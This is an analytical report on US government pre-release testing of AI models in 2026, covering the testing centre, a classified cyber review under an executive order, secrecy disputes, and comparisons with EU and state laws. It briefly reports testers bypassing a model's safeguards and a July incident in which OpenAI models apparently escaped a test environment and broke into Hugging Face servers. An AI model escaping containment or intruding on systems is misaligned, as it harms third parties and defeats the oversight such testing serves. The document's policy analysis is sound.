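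The programme belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not to the centre, and it does not test for dangerous abilities. NIST says the three initial tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It plans to start with very few outside models and expand over four phases. It warns that, with so few tasks, a good result does not mean a model will do as well on new data.

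Despite its similar name, the programme is different from testing under the agreements. It shows that NIST can keep an evaluation's questions secret and still publish the scores. That would be harder for the centre in some areas, because a precise score on a weapons task might help an attacker.

### What "more than 40 evaluations" means

NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations up to May 2026 may include assessments after release and "other research" as well as testing before release, since the sentence before the figure mentions all three. NIST did not name the models, so its statement does not establish that they were all American. It also did not say whether repeated tests of one model count separately, which could affect the total considerably, since Anthropic alone supplied several versions of its classifiers.

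Five published reports cover evaluations from that period, or roughly one for every eight evaluations if NIST counts each report as one evaluation. NIST lists four of them, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, several DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also published a trial exercise with Britain and Singapore in late 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was already public. The aim was to practise testing together, so the partners chose some tests that they expected to be too easy for the model. Only the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 concern American models before release, and public reports of that kind then stopped. In July 2026 the centre and the British institute published another joint assessment, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which UK AISI said was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

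The centre's work has changed at least one product before launch, if Anthropic's account of its classifiers is right. There is no public evidence that the centre's tests have ever delayed a release. In the clearest case, both institutes easily got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the launch, but the record doesn't show that Anthropic changed anything as a result. Releasing the model was defensible at the time, because its dangerous abilities were modest and its competitors' safeguards were also weak. The same result would be far more serious for a model that could help an amateur make a weapon.

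A delay could have happened without anyone outside knowing, because developers rarely announce launch dates far in advance. The tested models that were still unreleased in May 2026 may have been waiting for repairs, or may have been unfinished.

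## Who chooses what is tested, and who sees the results?

On 26 June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the centre go on publishing its research. They were Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he cited reports that the centre had been told to stop. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department houses the centre, received a copy.

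Budd did not object to security agencies testing models. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work alongside the centre. His case for publication was largely about American competitiveness. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's public reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked for publication only "to the extent possible", so he accepted that some results should stay secret.

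He also linked the halt to Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June. The order put security agencies in charge of a new, partly secret process for reviewing models.

### The review under Executive Order 14409

The White House order gave three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. They were the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. A model that passes the threshold is classed as a covered frontier model. The three bodies had to consult several other officials, including the secretary of commerce through the director of NIST, so NIST advises on the benchmark but does not control it.

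*New AI Executive Order*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, points out that federal policy previously relied on thresholds of computing power. A developer can calculate how much computing power it used to train a model, but it has to ask the government how the model compares with a secret benchmark.

The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting Cairncross, as well as the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The order does not require the NSA director to consult NIST, the centre's parent agency, at this stage.

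The wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director determines. One sentence covers assessing models, setting the threshold, and sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. The Federation of American Scientists takes this to mean that the director both sets the standard and rules on each model, and objects that no outsider has the position and expertise to catch errors. Budd understood it as a power to decide when to share assessments. If he is right, the official who judges how dangerous a model is can also decide whether its developer sees the assessment.

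A developer can ask for a ruling while a model is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public launch. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window. Trump called off a signing in May because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

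The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such models. Early access is a reasonable idea, since it lets a bank look for flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool. But the order has no criteria for choosing one bank over another, and early access may also have considerable commercial value.

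*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report by the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes an index of documents that the government has refused to release. In 28 of them, nearly all emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to Cairncross's office. Developers therefore probably propose their own customers, and officials approve some or all of them. The earliest record dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework for this process was finished.

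### What is voluntary, and what is left to the centre

The order does not oblige developers to take part, and it says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (9 July 2026) says that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also provided no new money.

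Developers may feel less free to refuse testing than the order's text suggests. A law firm warns in a note on Mondaq that participation could be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The ban on licensing applies only to what that section of the order authorises, so the government keeps its other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export authority against Anthropic. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the government, also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. The group makes that claim "on information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge.

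The order does not cancel the centre's own testing agreements, which are separate and cover more subjects. The classified benchmark measures cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave dangerous help with biology would not count as a covered frontier model. The centre could still test it under an agreement. For cyber, the order lets the lead agencies decide what work to give the centre. A Reuters report carried by CNA in October said that the centre plays a role in the new framework but did not describe that role.

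On 5 June, Trump issued a presidential memorandum on national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The Wall Street Journal noted that the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the testing centre.

### The halt in publication

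That observation comes from a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, which prompted Budd's letter and was reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Cairncross and other officials had directed the centre to stop publishing its "model assessments" while the government implemented the order. The centre was still evaluating models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI while they completed the order.

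The reported reason for the halt was therefore temporary, but the newspaper's sources also described a contest for control of testing. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more say over it, and they resented an order that seemed to give a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI had spoken to the administration about preserving the centre's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House, was among those who worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow new models. In the remarks the newspaper quoted, a White House spokeswoman said Cairncross was doing excellent work and the whole administration was working closely together, but she didn't address the halt.

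The order's main deadline passed on 1 August, and officials said they had met it, but the halt apparently continued. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", and that in August Congress had started asking why. Budd had already asked in June. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Officials could argue that they are still implementing the order, since the agencies have to maintain the benchmark as well as write it, but the halt would then have no obvious end date.

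However, the centre has not stopped publishing altogether. In July it and the British institute released their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That autumn it issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and in October Scale AI published the chemistry benchmark it had worked on with the centre. The guidance falls outside a halt on model assessments because it recommends practices to developers and does not disclose how any company's model performed. The Kimi K3 report is a model assessment, so officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model, or the halt may have been looser than the newspaper's sources thought.

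The halt also can't explain most of the gap in reports on American models, because the centre last published one on an unreleased American model in December 2024, a year and a half before Cairncross's reported direction and while Biden was still president. The direction's immediate effect in June was probably on reports like the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. It also made the centre less likely to resume the kind of reports on American models that it published in 2024.

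### The unpublished framework

The order also called for a voluntary framework setting out how developers submit models and how partners get access. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House has not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. Protect Democracy's complaint quotes an official as saying that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

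OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in advance, Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Developers of open-source models were largely left out, Stan (2026) wrote on 9 September in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. The exclusion of open-source developers matters less if the framework does not apply to them. People familiar with the plans told Politico that it would cover only the top products of American developers, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

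The framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it in September. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place. The week before the report, Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review. He called the process "productive" but did not say what the government found.

As far as the public record up to early December shows, the government has not released the framework since then. On 30 October it answered Protect Democracy's records request by withholding in full all 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government justified withholding it by citing national security, a 2015 law that protects cyber information companies share with the government, and the confidentiality of internal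 advice.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies only to properly classified information. The remark may have been careless, or someone may have classified the document later, which the law allows even after a request, under stricter conditions. A court could examine the claim, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on it.

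Protect Democracy had also asked what legal authority the administration was relying on. The government identified one relevant record and withheld that too. The record is a draft executive order, dated 24 May, that includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. An agency doesn't need much authority to accept a model that a company offers voluntarily. Legal authority matters more if officials use the process to restrict who can buy the model.

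Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order does not give it that power. The claim fits the temporary controls on Anthropic's models better than it fits the framework, whose text the group has not seen.

### American agencies first

The administration has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before the British institute does. Under the order, the federal government also receives a covered model before any other trusted partner, though the order does not mention foreign governments. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without prior British testing, which is consistent with such a request but does not show that the company was following one.

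The American government has a fair reason to want access first, since it may need time to repair its own systems. But this leaves British testers fewer days before launch, unless the developer delays it. It also gives the two institutes less chance to compare methods during testing, as they did in 2024. Altman said in September that working closely with the institutes in both countries would become more important as models improved.

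### Who directs the centre

The White House's influence over the centre apparently began before the June halt. Reuters reported in October, citing The Information, that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. If this is right, Cairncross was already co-managing the centre when he told it to stop publishing, and Budd had written to the two people best placed to reverse the decision.

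The same account, dated 12 October, said the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Four weeks later, the Associated Press said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named. The two reports may describe the same arrangement, but the Associated Press didn't identify the office.

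The centre also lacks a permanent director who might resist an instruction. In April a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House asked him to resign. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that they blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the acting director.

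The centre has never been legally independent of the president, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss. The reported change brings its staff closer to political decisions. When a department gives an order through its normal chain of command, there is usually someone who can object and a record of who was responsible. An informal arrangement makes it less likely that either will exist. The change could also help the centre if officials take its findings more seriously when they hear them directly.

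On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which now oversees much of this work. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also joined the force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments treat model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

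The relationship between the administration's AI task force and the centre is unclear. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that members of the task force met six companies that had signed the September safety pact on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, had already asked in November what role was left for government testing if developers chose their own evaluators.

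### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

A detailed account of what a model can do in cyber operations could help an attacker choose a model and a target. Published test questions could end up in developers' training data. Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to score just below it. If the government learns of a new ability before its adversaries do, it can use that ability or prepare a defence.

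Companies also want confidentiality, because submitting an unreleased model exposes designs, weaknesses and launch plans that competitors would like to see. Jenner & Block calls the order's confidentiality protections critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further. The government can't compel access under the order, so a developer might stop cooperating after a serious leak. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems makes those systems a more attractive target.

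Semafor's columnist thought the secrecy was less alarming than it looked, because nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe. The columnist thought the framework mainly gives the government early warning, and that publishing it would reveal little about how to test models. If that is right, officials should be careful not to let the public believe that a review has made a model safe.

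Publication lets outsiders check the tester's work. The 2024 reports show how many attempts each model got, which tools it had, and where the evaluators thought they had underestimated it. Without such details, readers can't tell whether a reassuring result may only reflect a weak test. Publication also puts pressure on the developer to fix faults, because its customers can see them. Protect Democracy adds that Congress can't oversee rules it hasn't seen, and that a company the government leaves out can't find out why.

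The group's complaint cites a July incident as evidence that disclosure can be quick. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI and the outside evaluators it had invited, METR and Redwood Research, had published long accounts of what went wrong. Researchers working on such failures still don't know whether the government's review tests for them.

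The government could resolve much of the conflict by treating its procedures separately from its results. Publishing deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and the way to challenge a decision would not show anyone how to attack a computer. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. Partial publication has also worked before: in 2024 the British institute kept its biology results private, while both institutes published their cyber scores. Whether to name trusted partners is a harder question, because the names reveal a developer's customers and might show attackers which organisations have better defences. But the government says it can't release any part of the seven-page framework, although the order already makes the framework's basic structure public.

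## How do the agreements differ from binding regulation?

A public authority can enforce binding regulation against a company whether or not the company agrees. Under the testing agreements, a developer chooses whether to sign, and apparently also whether to act on the centre's findings. Laws on frontier models remove some of these choices, but which ones varies by law. For example, three American states require large developers to publish safety documents, but none of them gives officials access to a model. A developer with a testing agreement may therefore show the federal government more than any state can demand.

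### The laws in outline

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, reaches furthest. It applies to general-purpose models on the EU market and adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the developer's main duties are to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office and has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026.

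The American state laws are narrower. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In September 2025 he signed its successor, SB 53, with a starting date of 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights its requirement that developers hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states has. Most of SB 315 also takes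 effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini.

For a little over a year, the federal government required companies to report on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden imposed the requirement in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

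US regulation of drugs and cars offers two useful comparisons. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Carmakers don't need approval, but they must certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some of the vehicles afterwards and can order recalls.

| | Testing agreements | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois | Order 14110 (revoked) | Drug approval | Car safety |
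|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody. Five developers have signed. | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers above a computing threshold, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Companies building or planning models above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for mainly biological data) | Anyone who wants to sell a new drug | Makers and importers of vehicles |
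| What triggers a duty | Unpublished terms | Crossing a threshold, entering the market, or a Commission request | A release, a serious incident, or a regular deadline | Plans to train, possession of a model, or test results | Trials on people, then sale | Sale, or discovery of a safety defect |
| What officials can compel | Nothing, as far as is known | Documents, source code, weights and access to the model | Summaries of risks and incident reports, plus a redacted audit in Illinois | Training plans, security measures and red-team results | Trial data and manufacturing details | Records, inspections and defect reports |
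| Who may stop a release | The developer | The Commission | No official, on safety grounds | Nobody | The FDA | NHTSA, mostly through recalls after sale |
| What becomes public | Whatever the centre releases | A list of systemic-risk models | Safety frameworks and release reports, plus an audit summary in Illinois | Nothing required | Reviews of approved drugs | Recalls and many investigation records |
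| Penalties | None known | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | Fines of up to $10,000, or a year in prison, for wilful refusal | Seizure, court orders and prosecution | Fines that can exceed $100 million for a related series |
| Who can challenge a decision | There is no formal decision to challenge | The developer, at the EU's Court of Justice | The developer, in court | The company, in federal court | The applicant, at a hearing and then in court | The maker, in court. Anyone may ask for an investigation. |

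### Who has to take part

A law can cover developers that would never sign a voluntary agreement, but it has to define which developers it covers. California and New York both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations used in training. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a company that trains a capable model more efficiently may stay below the threshold.

The revenue test leaves another gap. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a start-up with a frontier model to publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, but the penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same limit.

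The EU also sets a threshold for computing power, but the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission should often hear about a model well before its release. The American centre has no known right to such notice.

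### What officials can find out

The European Commission has by far the widest powers over information. *Article 91* lets it demand a developer's safety documents. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if those documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from EU countries.

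Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask a developer for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission sets the deadline and can make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests and learn the questions.

US state officials have to rely largely on developers' accounts of their models' risks. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. New York requires much the same.

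The Illinois auditor will see more, but will assess the company's compliance rather than directly measure what a model can do. The developer may also redact the audit report before sending it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, removing what it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (DLA Piper, 2026).

Executive Order 14110 would have been a useful middle course between the agreements and binding regulation. It required developers to give the government the results of their own red-teaming, but not to hand over the model. Officials could have compared those results with the centre's findings, although the order gave them little power to act on a bad result.

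### Who can stop a release

The EU doesn't require approval before a model is launched, but Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and danger alone is not enough. But a developer may break the duty to mitigate by releasing a model with a serious risk that it knows about and has not reduced. A developer could also argue in court that the Act does not give the Commission this interim power, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention it.

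New York's act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and doesn't have to show that a model is safe. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid costs.

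Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company. The FDA can refuse an application because the evidence is too weak, without proving that the drug is harmful. Under the car rules, by contrast, the government usually has to show that something is wrong with the vehicle. Recalls work fairly well for cars because the maker can trace the owners and repair the part. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers even faster, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published.

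### Publication, penalties and challenges

Regulation doesn't always lead to publication. The Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models but has to protect business secrets, and the Act's provisions on evaluations don't require it to publish the results. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 will publish only anonymous totals each year. The state laws require more disclosure from developers themselves, who must publish a safety framework explaining how they judge and manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model.

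A testing agreement could limit what a developer has to report under SB 53. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If an agreement with the centre were an enforceable contract with strict confidentiality terms, the developer might cite it to justify leaving the centre's findings out of its report. A memorandum of understanding that isn't a contract should not have this effect. New York's act has no such exception.

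EU fines can be much larger than California's. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of turnover. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the EU fine only after the Commission has sent the developer its preliminary findings and given it at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the Act.

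MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the attorney general can sue over a violation in the three states. If an attorney general decides not to act, members of the public can't enforce the law. In California, employees who assess risks can also sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

### A dangerous finding two weeks before launch

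Suppose that in February 2027 a large American developer with a testing agreement plans to release a model in two weeks. The centre finds that the model can guide an amateur through most of the steps in making a biological weapon. The developer's safeguards don't reliably prevent this.

The centre can report its findings to the developer at once and, depending on the agreement, probably to other agencies too. The developer can then delay the launch, strengthen the safeguards or go ahead as planned, and the centre has no known power to stop it from going ahead. The review under Executive Order 14409 might not apply, because models are selected for it by their cyber ability.

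The Commerce Department might still intervene using its export powers, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026. This is probably the quickest way to stop an American model, but Congress did not design those powers for testing, and there is no published threshold for how dangerous a finding must be before the department uses them.

In California, the developer would not have to report the finding within the state's 15-day limit, because it would not count as a "critical safety incident". That term covers actual harm and a few other events, such as a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's definition is the same, so its 72-hour limit would not apply either.

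The developer does have to follow its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, the California or New York attorney general could seek a penalty after the launch. But the developer could change the framework first, and would then have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by launch day, which might restrain it more, since a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation. In Illinois, the duties on frameworks and audits would not yet have taken effect.

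The Commission could act within the two weeks if the developer also planned to release the model in Europe. It would first have to learn of the finding, which the centre has no known duty to pass on. It could then demand the developer's documents and, if it saw signs of an infringement, order an interim ban. A fine would take longer, because the developer has more than two weeks to respond.

Under Order 14110, the developer would have had to report its own red-team results to the government, but it might have done so in a quarterly report that arrived after the launch. A drug company in this position would have needed the FDA's approval before it could launch. A carmaker could fix the fault without asking anyone. If it sold the cars without fixing the fault, it would have to report the defect within five working days of recognising it, and then repair the cars free of charge.

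### Proposals in Congress

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations take part in a testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

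The bill makes participation a condition of release but doesn't set a standard that a model must meet. In the two-week example, a developer that had cooperated fully could still release its model. The bill also assigns the programme to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, rather than to the centre. After about a year, the department would propose a permanent system to Congress.

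Other bills would have given the centre a basis in law. In 2024, a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, but neither became law. Such a law would make it harder for a president to close the centre, though developers could still refuse to take part.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has not become law either, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, is planning legislation for the new Congress. She and any other sponsor will have to introduce a new bill.

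### Voluntary testing or law?

Supporters of voluntary testing say that law is too slow for AI, and the EU's experience gives them some support. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and settled its procedures for evaluating models only in July 2026. But states have moved quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that an Illinois senator filed the first floor amendment to SB 315 on 11 May 2026 and that both houses had passed the bill by 29 May, with a House vote of 110 to 0. Illinois could borrow much of its text from California and New York. Despite the bill's quick passage, the audits don't start until 19 months after that vote.

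The centre can also change its tests whenever models change, while a number written into a statute stays the same until legislators amend it. A law can avoid part of this problem by leaving details to an agency. New York lets its new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

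Cooperation is harder to legislate, because the kind of help that Anthropic gave testers with its classifiers depends on staff who want the test to succeed. A company under compulsion might supply everything required without explaining any of it. The Commission forbids obstacles that "materially impede" an evaluation, but an outsider may struggle to tell obstruction from ordinary technical problems. Advocates of legislation can reply that compulsion and cooperation often coexist. Drug companies, for example, regularly discuss trial design with the FDA because they need its approval.

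I would expect the immaturity of the tests to be the hardest objection for advocates of a licence.

If the law set a pass mark, faults in the testers' tools, like those in the 2024 exercises, would affect who may sell a product. But a law does not need a pass mark. SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and requires it to publish them, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires only participation. Legal requirements can also improve the science of testing. After Congress required drug companies in 1962 to prove that their products worked, well-controlled trials became the normal standard of evidence.

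The main arguments for a law are that it would apply to more companies, last longer and carry penalties. The centre's agreements bind, at most, the five companies that signed them. Defenders of voluntary testing can answer that those five build many of the most capable models, and that a law would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its weights online. The point about foreign developers is fair, but it doesn't justify letting American companies opt out.

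Compulsory rules can end sooner than voluntary agreements. Order 14110 was compulsory, but a new president revoked it on his first day, while the voluntary agreements survived in revised form. A statute is harder to remove, but legislators can still amend it, as the EU did to parts of its AI Act in 2026. Federal law could also override the state acts, and some companies have lobbied for this.

Sanctions matter most when a developer has a strong commercial reason to ignore a finding. Supporters of the agreements argue that concern for its reputation already motivates a company to behave well, and companies' record on their voluntary commitments offers some evidence of whether it does. But this concern is a weak incentive when the finding is secret. A $1 million penalty may not be much more effective against a company that expects to earn billions from a model.

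Together, these arguments more clearly support a legal duty to give testers access and report serious findings than a licence that depends on a test score. The duty would apply even to companies that refuse to take part voluntarily, and it would not require more precise tests than those available now.

### How a voluntary practice becomes an obligation

States can make a voluntary practice legally binding without a new federal statute. The California and New York legislatures both noted that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and then required large developers to have one.

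The state acts can also give legal force to standards that NIST has no power to impose. A large developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards and industry best practice. A developer that says in its framework that it follows a particular NIST method must then do so or risk a penalty. Both states may also accept a federal guidance document on incident reporting in place of their own rules, if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option breaks state law if it fails to follow the guidance.

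In Europe, a developer under investigation can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding. The developer volunteers the terms but can't later withdraw them at will.

Government purchasing is another route. NIST's SP 800-171 sets security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive federal information. The Defense Department wrote these requirements into its contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in its defence and NASA contracts. Federal agencies could similarly buy only models that the centre has tested, which would be a fairly small step because the centre already works on federal purchasing.

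Private customers can do the same. A bank might require its AI supplier to take part in testing before each major release, and could sue for breach of contract if the supplier skipped a test, even though the centre itself could do nothing. An insurer might make testing a condition of cover. The Federal Trade Commission could also take action against a company that deceived consumers by falsely advertising that the government had tested its models.

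Negligence law works more slowly. A person who suffers harm can seek damages from a company that failed to take reasonable care. Courts often consider what others in the industry do, but a company can follow common practice and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, even though most of the industry had not adopted them.

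If testing by the centre became normal, a developer that avoided it might look careless in a lawsuit. A developer that took part and ignored a bad result could be in a worse position, because the result would show that it knew of the danger. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer vague reports or no test at all. An injured person who sued would also have to show that the missing test or ignored warning led to the harm, which is difficult when a criminal has misused the model.

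Secrecy makes such a case even harder, because a court can't easily compare a developer's conduct with industry practice when the agreements, most of the results and the developers' responses are unpublished.

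## Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

A company can usually abandon a voluntary commitment, so whether it keeps one depends a good deal on how burdensome it is. The testing agreements are too secret for outsiders to judge how well developers have kept them. Outsiders have better evidence on the promises AI companies have made in public and on similar schemes in older industries.

### What a developer weighs

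Suppose a developer has finished a model and has to decide whether to give it to the centre before launch. If it considers only its own interests, it will submit the model when

E + R + pL > D + S + qF

On the left, E is the value of the testers' expertise, including any faults they find early enough to repair cheaply, and R is the gain in reputation. L is the company's loss from a harsher law, and p is how much submitting the model lowers the chance of that law. On the right, D, S and F are the company's losses from delay, exposing secrets and an unwelcome finding, and q is the probability of that finding.

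The figures in this table are invented, and are in millions of dollars.

| | Ordinary launch | Rival about to launch | Weak threat of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (E) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reputation (R) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lower chance of a $1 billion law (pL) | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| **Total gain** | **90** | **90** | **50** |
| Five days' delay (D) | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Exposure of secrets (S) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
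| 20% chance of a $100 million finding (qF) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total cost** | **55** | **105** | **55** |
| Submit the model? | Yes | No | No |

In the ordinary launch, each day of delay costs $5 million. When a rival is about to launch, it costs $15 million, because customers who leave may not come back. In the last column, submitting the model lowers the chance of a law by one percentage point instead of five. The model is equally dangerous in all three cases. Real developers can't reliably estimate most of these terms. Executives who care about safety for its own sake would also add something to the left side.

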